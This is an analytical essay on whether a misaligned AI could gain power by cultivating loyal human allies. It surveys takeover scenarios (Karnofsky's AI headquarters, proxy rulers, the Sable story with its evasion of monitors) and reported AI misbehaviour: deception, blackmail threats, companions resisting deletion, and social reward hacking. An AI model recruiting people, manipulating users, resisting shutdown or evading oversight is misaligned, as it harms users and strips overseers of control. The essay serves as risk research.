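# Cultivated human allies in accounts of how a misaligned AI could gain power

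## Why a misaligned AI might need people, and how it could win them

A cultivated ally is a person who helps an AI system out of loyalty developed through a relationship with it. Many accounts of how an AI system with the wrong aims could gain power include such allies, because software cannot sign a lease, carry a parcel or vote by itself. Other writers expect that such a system could get all the help it needed through money, threats or lies. The disagreement is relevant to AI companies, which already choose how warm and human-like to make their products' characters.

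A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey by an international group of experts, describes two ways training can produce such aims. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither problem requires the AI to be conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the idea that only a conscious AI could be dangerous as a common misconception.

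The worry about more capable AI systems rests on the argument, set out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), that some intermediate steps help with almost any final goal. These include acquiring resources and getting other agents to cooperate, whether by manipulating them or by forming coalitions with them. If that is right, a misaligned system would have a use for human help whatever its final goal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that predictions of inevitable power-seeking mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. He does accept a weaker version of the worry, that AI systems behave unpredictably and some of their odd behaviour could turn out to be both persistent and destructive.

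Takeover means that an AI system, or several acting together, gains control that humans can no longer reverse. Policy documents often use the wider term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that term for any scenario in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether one system or many are involved and whether the outcome is accidental or intended. The philosophy paper *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes takeover by a misaligned AI from the case in which a few people use an obedient AI to seize power for themselves, which can happen without any misalignment.

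*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, with no planned seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues note that these institutions have so far needed people. By their figures, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US economic output, and labour's share of output stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms and governments that depend on people as workers, customers and taxpayers have a reason to look after them. That reason weakens as machines outcompete people in one function after another, and Kulveit and colleagues include companionship among those functions.

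Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some who consider human extinction plausible and others who expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a major threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none at all.

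A persona is the character an AI system presents to users, including its name, tone, warmth and claims about its feelings. According to Amodei, a model picks up a vast range of humanlike personas from the human writing in its first phase of training, and researchers believe that later training selects one or more of them. A developer therefore has partial control over the persona. The persona may also affect how people treat the system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's suggestion that some AIs may take on human traits to appeal to our compassion.

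### What people can supply

The most obvious reason a misaligned AI might need people is physical work. The powerful AI Amodei describes has no body, but it can direct humans, order materials and operate equipment through a computer. He doubts that lacking a body would limit it much, because people already do a great deal for others they have never met. It could also take over existing robots or speed up the development of new ones. So its need for human labor is probably greatest early on and shrinks as computers control more machinery.

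A misaligned AI might also need people to own property for it, because the barrier to AI ownership is legal and engineering does not remove it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines human allies who rent servers and buy property where AI systems can run safe from shutdown. Because the property would belong to a human on paper, the authorities could find it very hard to notice the danger and respond.

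Some American legislators want to state in statute that AI systems are not legal persons. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. The Ohio General Assembly lists the bill as having reached a House committee, but not as passed by either chamber. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a similar proposal, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, support the general policy and argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be both unjustified and disastrous. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research and policy group, lists among its publications a September 2026 article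 that calls a ban on AI personhood premature. Such bans would stop an AI from owning property directly. They would do less to stop a willing human from holding property in their own name and following an AI's wishes, and they might make such a person more valuable to the AI.

People also control access to places and decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Models have improved since, but greater skill does not give a system an identity document, so it would still need a person or a false identity. Ngo and colleagues mention persuasion, along with hacking, as a way into guarded manufacturing facilities. In their other example, personal assistants emotionally manipulate their users, feed them biased information and are given increasingly important tasks, until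 the assistants are in effect running large companies. A person in this second case may help only by approving a recommendation.

Finally, people can defend an AI against being shut down. A misaligned system might spread copies of itself, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that it could more simply persuade people to leave it plugged in. People might also defend AI systems politically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that as people form stronger emotional attachments to these systems, some may try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. It adds that nobody knows how common such motives are or whether people could act on them effectively.

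A shutdown needs people to order it and carry it out, and other people can object. One dispute is over whether rights for AI would stand in the way of switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four prominent figures who fear they would, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari. The paper argues that even if an AI counted as a person, US law would permit a reversible suspension, with the system's state in storage, in almost every case that matters for safety, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Support for AI rights is not a sign that an AI has manipulated anyone, and many of the arguments for it have nothing to do with affection for a chatbot.

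These kinds of help require different levels of commitment. A stranger can run an errand in an afternoon. Someone who holds property for an AI for years, or campaigns publicly to keep it running, has to stay committed even when faced with awkward questions.

### Five ways of getting help

An AI could get people's help through attachment, shared conviction, payment, threats or deception. Karnofsky gives a similar list of manipulation, deception, threats, and promises of good treatment later. Most of these methods involve persuasion, which means changing what people believe, want or do through communication. Persuasion that works by deceit or by exploiting a weakness is manipulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman in general intelligence.

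Attachment is an emotional bond with an AI that makes losing the AI distressing. An attached helper acts for the AI's sake or to avoid losing it. As early as 2022, Ngo and colleagues pointed to users who were romantically attached to Replika, a companion chatbot.

Some people may help an AI out of shared conviction, believing that humans should have less control over AI or that a particular system deserves its freedom. They may never have had a close relationship with an AI or been recruited by one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that loss of control could result from deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems.

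A paid helper can know very little about who they are working for or why. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks on an online marketplace built for AI agents to hire people. Of these, 99 were posted through automated channels, but the site's data labelled all 99 posters as human. People can also post through automated channels, so 99 is not a count of AI employers. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose, and had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program was employing them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for replication across platforms and over time before anyone generalises from these figures.

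A misaligned AI could threaten people with harm or exposure. Karnofsky thinks threats might win the cooperation of political leaders or company heads, whose positions would give the AI further options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an early version of a leading chatbot that produced messages threatening a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without assuming anything about whether an AI has beliefs. Under this definition, an AI deceives when it regularly leads others to believe false things, and does so because this serves some end other than accuracy. The paper's best-known example is a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got a person to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it by posing as a human with impaired vision.

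The table gives the typical case for each means.

| Means | Does the helper know it is an AI? | Do they know its aim? | Would they go on once the aim was exposed? | Kind of helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Usually | Seldom in full | Possibly, since the loyalty is to the AI itself | Cultivated ally |
| Shared conviction | Yes | Yes, or they believe so | Yes, if the real aim is the one they share | Cultivated ally, if the conviction grew through a relationship with the AI; otherwise an independent supporter |
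| Payment | Often not | Seldom; they see only the task | Some might, for enough money | Hired helper |
| Threat | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only while the threat holds | Coerced helper |
| Deception | Often not | No | Rarely, since the help rested on a false belief | Unwitting helper |

The three kinds of helper that matter most in this debate differ in how learning the truth affects their reason to help, as the fourth column shows. A cultivated ally's reason does not depend on ignorance, so it may survive the discovery, but it may also be destroyed if the ally feels betrayed by a friend. A hired helper works for money or another reward, without loyalty, and can weigh the next reward against what they have learned. An unwitting helper is mistaken about whom or what they are helping, so learning the truth removes their reason to help.

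Real cases will not always fit one row. A worker who takes a job from an AI, believing a human posted it, is both hired and unwitting. Attachment can also rest on a lie about who is speaking. Park and colleagues describe the danger of an AI that poses as a sympathetic human to draw a vulnerable person towards violence; that person may feel deep loyalty to a human who does not exist. Even a user who knows their companion is an AI may be wrong about its aim, and only exposure of that aim would show whether deception or attachment had kept them helping.

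Park and colleagues drew an early version of this division when they asked how an autonomous AI might acquire power over people. They borrowed the terms "soft power" and "hard power" from international relations. Soft power influences people through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, and their examples are AI girlfriends and boyfriends, AI-led religions and AI-led media campaigns. Attachment and shared conviction fall under this heading. Hard power coerces people through violence, the threat of violence and threats of economic harm. They argue that deception promotes both kinds of power.

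Neither of their lists includes ordinary payment. They do describe AI systems that control most of the economy's resources and spend them on deception, through selective lobbying and misleading research, as wealthy humans have done. But they leave out the hired helper who does a job for a fee and asks no questions. The sceptics about loyalty rest much of their case on this kind of helper and on the unwitting one.

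The dispute is over whether attachment gives an AI anything it couldn't also get through payment, threats and deception. If it does, the design of AI personas could affect how much power a misaligned AI can gain. Otherwise, a colder persona would do little to hinder such an AI.

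## The case that loyal human allies are a main route to takeover

People own the machines that AI systems run on, can enter the buildings that house them, and can switch the systems off. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for AI systems trying to disempower humanity, but human allies play a large part in his account of how such systems might get around it. Later writers have put more weight on the personal bond between the ally and the AI.

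### Property in a human's name

Karnofsky assumes AI systems no smarter than people, so their advantage would be their numbers. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The estimate comes from a simplified model in which such an AI arrives around 2036. Karnofsky leaves aside why AI systems would turn on humanity and asks only whether they could win if they did.

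Such a population would be vulnerable in a few known data centres, because humans could attack or shut down those sites once the threat was obvious. The AIs would therefore want their own site, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could give human allies valuable inventions and advice on making money, and the allies could then acquire the property and servers. A fairly modest site could house a huge number of AIs, which would then earn money, do research and recruit more people. In time the base might have enough weapons and supporters to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Outsiders might see that the AIs wanted autonomy but still not know how serious the threat was.

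*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the essay without mentioning the allies. It goes straight from wide deployment to AIs gathering their resources at sites safe from human interference. That is a fair reading, because Karnofsky's argument depends on the sites, and he treats allies as one way to get them. The AIs could also deceive the company that hosts them about what its servers are doing, or make a deal with a government.

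The recruiting methods he describes are just as mixed, and none of them requires affection. But affection would strengthen one of them, the promise of good treatment later, which he imagines the AIs making sincerely. No court would enforce such a promise, and the reward would come only after the AIs had won and no longer needed the helper. Anyone who accepted would have to trust an AI's word for years, which would probably be easier for someone who already thought of the AI as a friend.

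### Allies who care about the AI itself

People who are attached to a misaligned AI could be more dependable allies than people who agree with its aims. Someone who agrees with the aims may leave when the plan changes or when a critic shows them that the plan is bad, but someone devoted to the AI has less reason to. Devoted allies might also be hard to spot, because they need not share an ideology. A shutdown system that relies on one authorised person fails if that person would rather protect the AI.

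In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected increasingly humanlike AI systems to form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. A comment on the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares very strong persuasion to falling in love, which can happen even to people who know the other person is bad for them. If the comparison holds, good arguments against an AI would do little to protect someone already attached to it. The comment offers no evidence that an AI could produce this effect at will.

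*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, gives a fuller version of the case. It looks for the lowest level of persuasive ability that would be enough for a takeover. In its scenario, an AI chooses human proxies and helps them take over a country, each seeking power in their own name. The AI backs several at once and puts more effort behind those who make progress. The author expects a superintelligent AI to have much faster routes, but argues that this one must be possible because humans have taken over countries before.

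The author uses religion to consider how an AI might find its proxies. Adults who already hold other beliefs are hard to convert, so religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption. An AI would have an advantage over any human cult leader, because it could answer its followers whenever they spoke to it. It could also appeal to some people through romance and to others through religious awe or the wish to feel intellectually special. The author sees traces of all three appeals in the relationships some troubled users already have with chatbots.

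The first targets, in this account, would be the people who run AI companies. The author suspects that they are easier to win over than most people, because they tend to expect good things from AI and people favour what they helped to create. An AI with such an ally would gain influence over a company whose models write code for much of the world and talk to almost a billion people. The suspicion is a guess, and one could equally guess that these executives are harder to win over, since they know how their own staff shape a chatbot's manner. abramdemski, in *abramdemski's shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts, raises a similar concern about anyone at a leading AI company whom an AI might seduce, and worries most about those in leadership. This version of the case requires very few allies, as long as they are in the right jobs.

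A reply to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a likeable, not necessarily clever AI that would hardly need a plan. Several talented people become attached to it and take on difficult joint projects for its benefit, such as winning over a politician who normally avoids computers, improving the AI's capabilities or discrediting people who want to act against it. The AI may encourage them, or they may start on their own. The commenter has in mind something like OpenAI's GPT-4o, which users campaigned to keep. Such an AI would give people who would not otherwise work together a shared basis for trust. The commenter thinks that even five slightly above-average people with different skills could be formidable if they trusted one another in this way.

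This account doesn't require a superhuman strategist. It may not require any intention on the AI's part either, because the admirers could think up the projects themselves in response to how the AI talks to them. The AI would then gain power without having sought it, at least at first. Whether that ended in takeover would depend on what the AI did with its improved capabilities and its political allies.

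### Winning trust before asking for anything

A more calculating AI would have its own reason to form relationships. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, and that approaching the wrong person could give away part of the plan. An AI might lower that risk by building considerable trust with someone before manipulating them. The manipulation could be slight, such as a nudge when the person is choosing between two actions. The person might never learn that there was a plan, which would make them both a cultivated ally and an unwitting helper.

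Bengio and colleagues list cultivating loyal allies alongside several methods that need no trust. A misaligned AI could pay individuals or companies, blackmail people or hack infrastructure. In a strict hierarchy, it would only have to influence the leaders, who direct everyone below them. A dictator might serve its purposes in return for technological or political advantages, which would require no affection on either side. The paper therefore supports the view that human help could matter a great deal while robots remain limited. But they give loyalty a smaller role, as a way to keep recruitment secret.

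The paper also describes how sympathy for AI could help create the danger. Some well-intentioned people may want a more humanlike AI and give it the goal of preserving itself. Bengio and colleagues think our tendency to see consciousness in machines, together with ordinary empathy, could be enough to motivate them. These people would have acted out of fondness for the idea of such a system before it existed, without any AI recruiting them.

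In one AI safety story, the AI is a helpful, unobtrusive assistant that encourages its users to spend time with friends and family. Users credit it with saving marriages and relieving depression. When the company's own safety staff warn that its real aims are unknown, few people listen, because the product has done them so much good. The directors eventually approve whatever it suggests. The story is not evidence that this is likely, but it describes a kind of loyalty that demands much less of people than a cult does. The assistant's admirers make no great sacrifice and only have to trust it more than they trust its critics.

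### How persuasive AI systems are now

Linch (2026) makes a broader case in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, published in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Linch argues that AI persuasion is already well within the human range, could soon exceed the best humans, and would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. It could also do great harm without a takeover, for instance by spreading false beliefs while people are trying to manage the arrival of superhuman AI. Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics, for example, which does not require anything like hypnosis.

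The evidence is strongest for short conversations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments by researchers from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people about policy issues and donations to charity. AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans, who could match them only when the researchers artificially constrained the AI. Linch adds that short chats with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with effects that lasted for months.

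Winning loyal allies would take a different kind of influence. In an October article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch counts relationship-building as part of persuasion and stresses that all such abilities are hard to measure. In the December article, Linch places mid-2026 systems between ordinary people and professionals in real-world settings, which include sustained relationships and movement-building. One reason for the lower estimate is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI could already do most of a good salesperson's job, adoption in those industries would probably be closer to the very rapid uptake among software engineers.

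The donation experiments bear more directly on loyalty than opinion surveys do, because donors give something up. But the sums were small and went to charity, so donating after a chat with an AI doesn't show a willingness to make sacrifices for the AI.

Linch's claim about takeover also covers more than loyalty. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes crude threats and simple payment but includes lies, pressure, misleading selections of true facts, and attempts to change what people expect others to do. For example, an AI might convince each of several generals that the rest support a coup. Superhuman persuasion could therefore be central to a takeover even if nobody felt any affection for the AI.

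### The argument in steps

These accounts disagree about how clever the AI would be and how much its allies would know. The argument they have in common runs roughly like this:

1. For some time, a misaligned AI would need people to hold property for it, make decisions in its favour or defend it against shutdown.
2. It could talk privately with a very large number of people, including some with useful skills, money or positions.
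3. Some of these people would come to love or deeply trust it.
4. Some of those who did would act for it at real cost to themselves, and would keep going as the requests became more serious.
5. Their help would give the AI lasting power before other people understood what was happening and stopped it.

The second step is easy to accept. AI companies already reach an enormous number of people, and the hundreds of millions of copies in Karnofsky's example could each hold a private conversation. The third has some support, since users were already falling in love with companion chatbots in 2022. The fourth is the weakest, because much less is known about what people who love an AI would do for it. Even if all five steps hold, they show only that loyalty is a possible route to takeover rather than a main one, since other means might work as well.

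### From affection to costly action

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites cases of "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions that develop during long exchanges with a chatbot, to argue that people attached to a chatbot can do more for it than pay a subscription. According to the post, people in this state act in the interest of AIs, or at least of AI personas that spread from one user to another. Some wreck their lives and gain only a feeling of being historically important or intellectually special.

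Such cases would show that a chatbot can lead someone to act greatly against their own interests. They would be weaker evidence that this behaviour is useful to an AI. A person having a breakdown would struggle to manage property for years or win a politician's confidence. The author accepts that people vulnerable to current systems are probably more mentally ill than average, and supposes that more capable models will affect a wider range of people. This last claim may be right, but the post gives no data for it.

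The commenter who imagined the likeable AI also noticed that the people who fall in love with chatbots may not be the most practical recruits. Those would be engineers, security experts and possibly criminals, whom the commenter expects to be mostly young and male. The people the commenter had seen declaring love for a chatbot were mostly older, and around four-fifths of them were women. That figure deserves little weight because it is one person's impression from the internet. The commenter's two explanations are more useful because they have different implications. Young men may dislike the way most chatbots write, in which case a different persona could win them over. Or they may be more interested in how language models work and so less easily mystified, in which case a new persona would change little.

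A large number of users strengthens the argument somewhat. If one person in a million would make a serious sacrifice for an AI, a billion users would include a thousand such people. That rate is invented for illustration, and even a thousand people scattered across the world might include very few with access to anything important. The AI would also have to find them without alarming other users, and the suggestion by Bengio and colleagues about building trust first would matter most at this step.

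Other replies to the post disagree about what makes people act against their own interests. One commenter thinks persuasion mainly means working out what someone wants and choosing arguments to fit. An AI that could simulate a person accurately could test arguments on the simulation first. Another commenter doubts that this explains the most extreme cases. Charles Manson, the American cult leader, controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and many cult leaders seem to change what their followers value. A chatbot cannot live with its followers or give them drugs, so it may have less control over them than Manson had over his. But a further reply points out that an AI can also use images, video and sound, or recruit a charismatic human to persuade people in person.

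### Whether other people would stop it

Even committed allies might fail if other people saw what they were doing. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation in which a friend of the author raised this objection. The friend compared power to an efficient market, where easy gains are rare because so many people are looking for them. Human societies also differ from computers, which may be fine one minute and hacked the next, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back.

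The author replies that dictators such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte gained control of states anyway, and that a superintelligent AI working through human proxies should be able to do the same. The author thinks these rulers had enough power for an AI's purposes, even if they had to work within limits set by other people. Stalin had the atomic bomb built, and an AI with a comparable hold on industry could order the construction of the infrastructure it would need to operate without humans.

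Luck is a harder problem for the comparison. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and perhaps nobody can arrange such a chance. The author answers that an AI could wait too, and that AI may cause a crisis of its own, for example through mass unemployment. Dictators have also been unusually open in their desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before acting on them. If such ambition is rare in general but common among dictators, it probably helped them succeed. To deal with the remaining role of luck, the author relies on the AI backing many proxies at once.

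The reply rebuts the claim that societies always stop such attempts, but it is weak evidence that affection leads people to make sacrifices. The rulers it names had devoted followers, but they also offered pay, promotion and a political programme, and they punished people who disobeyed. Their careers are evidence that human followers can put someone in control of a state, but they don't show how much love for the leader contributed.

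The examples are also selected for success. The author admits that most people with such ambitions fail, and none of these rulers won power repeatedly in different countries, which would have been better evidence of a skill that works anywhere. Backing many proxies would help with a high failure rate only if one failure did not bring down the others. For an AI, one failure may do so, because investigators who traced a plot to a particular model would have reason to examine everyone close to it, and the developer could withdraw the model.

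Karnofsky has a better answer to the claim that people would notice in time. He expects some warning signs, as there are before civil wars and revolutions, but even then people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to act together. AI systems waiting for such a moment would mostly behave well until it came, and a few isolated incidents would not lead the world to stop using AI. Loyal allies could make the signs harder to act on, because sincere human defenders of the AI would dispute every alarming report.

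If an AI did work through would-be rulers, their loyalty would also matter after they took power. A proxy who controlled a country might decide that they no longer needed the AI, or begin to fear it. The post mentions a similar problem between dictators and their subordinates, which its author expects modern surveillance to reduce, but does not discuss the one between the dictator and the AI. A ruler devoted to the AI would be less likely to turn against it. Devotion might be more valuable after the takeover than at the start, when the proxy's own ambition would be reason enough to accept help.

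### How long an AI would need people

The argument depends on a period in which the AI is capable enough to attempt a takeover but still needs human help. Bengio and colleagues expect an AI to rely on human industry for its energy and hardware until robots become as dexterous and commonplace as people. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a highly persuasive AI would do with power if it could not run civilisation by itself. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of giving AI the right aims was solved, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work. This plan depends more on public trust than on a few devoted allies.

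The Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shows how little of a takeover might depend on loyalty, because several of its steps succeed without anyone feeling anything for the AI. Sable is built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video retelling, Sable thinks for sixteen hours across 200,000 specialised chips. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Later it shapes the smaller model that Galvanic derives from it to suit its own goals. SuperSummary's study guide, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that Galvanic's monitoring fails because Sable's reasoning shifts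 into a form the monitors cannot recognise.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story's details as a forecast. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they call the plot an arbitrary choice among many routes to the same outcome. If they are right, an AI that failed to win loyal allies would use another route. A sudden jump in ability would also shorten the time it needed human help.

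Linch has moved some way towards expecting such a jump. Most of the December article predates a report on the acceleration of AI research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. After that report and other updates, Linch still thinks much of the analysis points in the right direction, but now considers superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. Linch also leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the greater priority. If AI research becomes fully automated first, an AI might gain superhuman persuasion at about the same time as other abilities that make human allies less necessary.

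A commenter on the LessWrong post expected a similar order for different reasons. Humans evolved under much more pressure to persuade each other than to do mathematics, so the best human persuaders may be harder for AI to beat than the best mathematicians. Training an AI to persuade may also be slow, because it takes a long time to find out whether an attempt worked.

The timing matters less for a likeable AI with talented admirers, because it could attract them with ordinary charm, rather than superhuman persuasion, while it still depended on human help. The argument's least supported claim is that these admirers would give the AI more than affection.

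## The case that attachment to AI weakens human control without any plot

A takeover through loyal allies requires some people to make real sacrifices for an AI, and there is little evidence that they would. Other writers describe a loss of human control in which nobody has to sacrifice much. In these accounts, bonds with AI matter because a great many people could form them, and because companies and governments respond to what large numbers of people want.

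### Institutions that no longer need people

People steer the economy, the state and culture on purpose by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the fact that these institutions need people. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems produced most of the taxable wealth and machines did most of the policing, other states could also come to need their citizens less and ignore them more easily. Citizens might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. A government that could predict and prevent unrest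 would also have less to fear from an angry public.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

None of this requires a misaligned AI. Each system could do exactly what its users asked, and each firm or ministry could adopt it because it worked better than the alternative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People could interrupt that progress, but whether they want to may depend partly on how they feel about the systems they already use.

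### How culture could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas, habits and values that spread when people copy them. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do. Others spread because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. This has limited how much harm ideologies could do, though they have still done a great deal.

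AI could gradually remove the limit. It already suggests phrasings to human writers and cheaply produces songs, pictures and essays fitted to each person's taste. As AI systems also start to choose what people see and join their conversations, an idea's success will depend more on how easily AI can reproduce it and less on what it does for people. Eventually AI systems might exchange ideas mostly with one another. An ideology that harmed all its human followers could then survive because AI systems would keep spreading it. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, but new products of AI may appear too quickly for them to learn the same wariness towards each one.

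The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile or manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then draw similar behaviour from another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small. But nobody planned Sydney's spread, and people contributed to it just by sharing something that fascinated them.

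AI companions play only a small part in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They say that most people can't easily get limitless affection and patience from other humans, that AI can supply both, and that a growing number of people describe leading models as close friends. They list enchanting digital romantic partners among the things society has not yet learned to handle. In their milder scenario, AI companions become people's coworkers, advisers, partners and therapists. They don't consider this obviously bad in itself, but they think it would leave people far less able to steer their culture. They also recommend tracking how common and how deep human–AI relationships become.

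Two other passages come closer to the idea of a cultivated ally. In one, Kulveit and colleagues observe that some people are trying, out of self-interest, to reduce the stigma against intense relationships with AI. The other is part of their most extreme cultural scenario, in which AI-driven content and interactions exploit human weaknesses and direct people's energy towards goals useful to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues do not argue that attached users would shield an AI from regulation or shutdown.

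Amodei does not take that step in his discussion of people's bonds with AI either. He lists concern about romantic relationships with AI among the early hints that AI could make human life worse through normal business incentives and transactions that people nominally consent to. He wonders whether an AI could invent a religion and convert millions, or whether people might lead good but unfree lives, with an AI telling them what to do at every moment. Elsewhere he treats "AI girlfriends" as a sign of how much psychological influence models already have. There he worries that an unscrupulous leader could use much stronger influence of this kind to secure loyalty, or that an AI company could brainwash its own users, and in both cases the loyalty would go to whoever controlled the AI.

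### Relationships that change what people want

The usual way to align an AI system is to specify what people want and then have people judge whether the system delivers it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a lasting relationship interferes with both steps, because the AI influences what its user wants and the user's feelings about the AI influence how they judge it. An assistant could therefore get better ratings by becoming better liked, without giving better advice.

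Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues in this way to meet a short-term target at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. The target might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings. Flattery is a familiar example. Another is using emotion to stop a user from ending the relationship, which conflicts with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify an AI or shut it down without it resisting. Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. A user who already dreads losing a chatbot may keep it even without such an appeal.

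Kirk and colleagues suspect that these effects are most worrying when neither the AI nor the user intends them. People can learn to recognise a manipulator, but it is much harder to guard against a side effect of a relationship they enjoy.

Attachment to AI adds to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who count consumer choice among the ways people deliberately steer the economy. If a product gradually changes what its customers want, they still appear to choose freely, but their choices do less to correct the product. Their votes on how governments should regulate it could also become less of a check.

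It is unclear how strong the effect is. Kirk and colleagues note that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, and that most people did not have close relationships with AI at the time of writing. They expected such relationships to become more common as AI systems remembered more about each user and did more on the user's behalf. An assistant that knows someone's history is hard to replace, even for someone who doesn't want a digital friend.

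### The wish to protect an AI

Attachment to an AI usually means turning to it for comfort, but a person may also want to comfort the AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) separates the two because companions can express needs and distress. Companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to encourage this. The paper cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to leave.

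Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, call this tendency of companions a "propensity to engender protectiveness". They quote a Replika user who worried about how the companion would go on if they could no longer talk. The user did not claim to know whether it was sentient but still cared what happened to it.

AI safety researchers have long asked whether an AI would let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues ask whether people who care about an AI would be willing to switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous. They call this the empathic shutdown problem and compare it to the way families protect relatives who have committed crimes. They also worry that people might press developers to remove safety limits too early, having come to see them as unfair restrictions on a friend.

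Evidence shows that some people feel an impulse to protect a machine that objects to being turned off. In one experiment, participants left a small humanoid robot on more often when it objected fearfully to being turned off than when it made no objection. Many gave compassion as a reason. However, they gave up nothing by leaving the robot running in a laboratory, and they had no reason to think it dangerous. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, lost his job after defending the company's LaMDA chatbot, which had reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. He sought a lawyer for it, campaigned publicly for its rights and disclosed confidential information, and Google dismissed him. His case shows that an AI without any known plan can inspire someone to defend it at serious personal risk, but he was one employee, and he failed.

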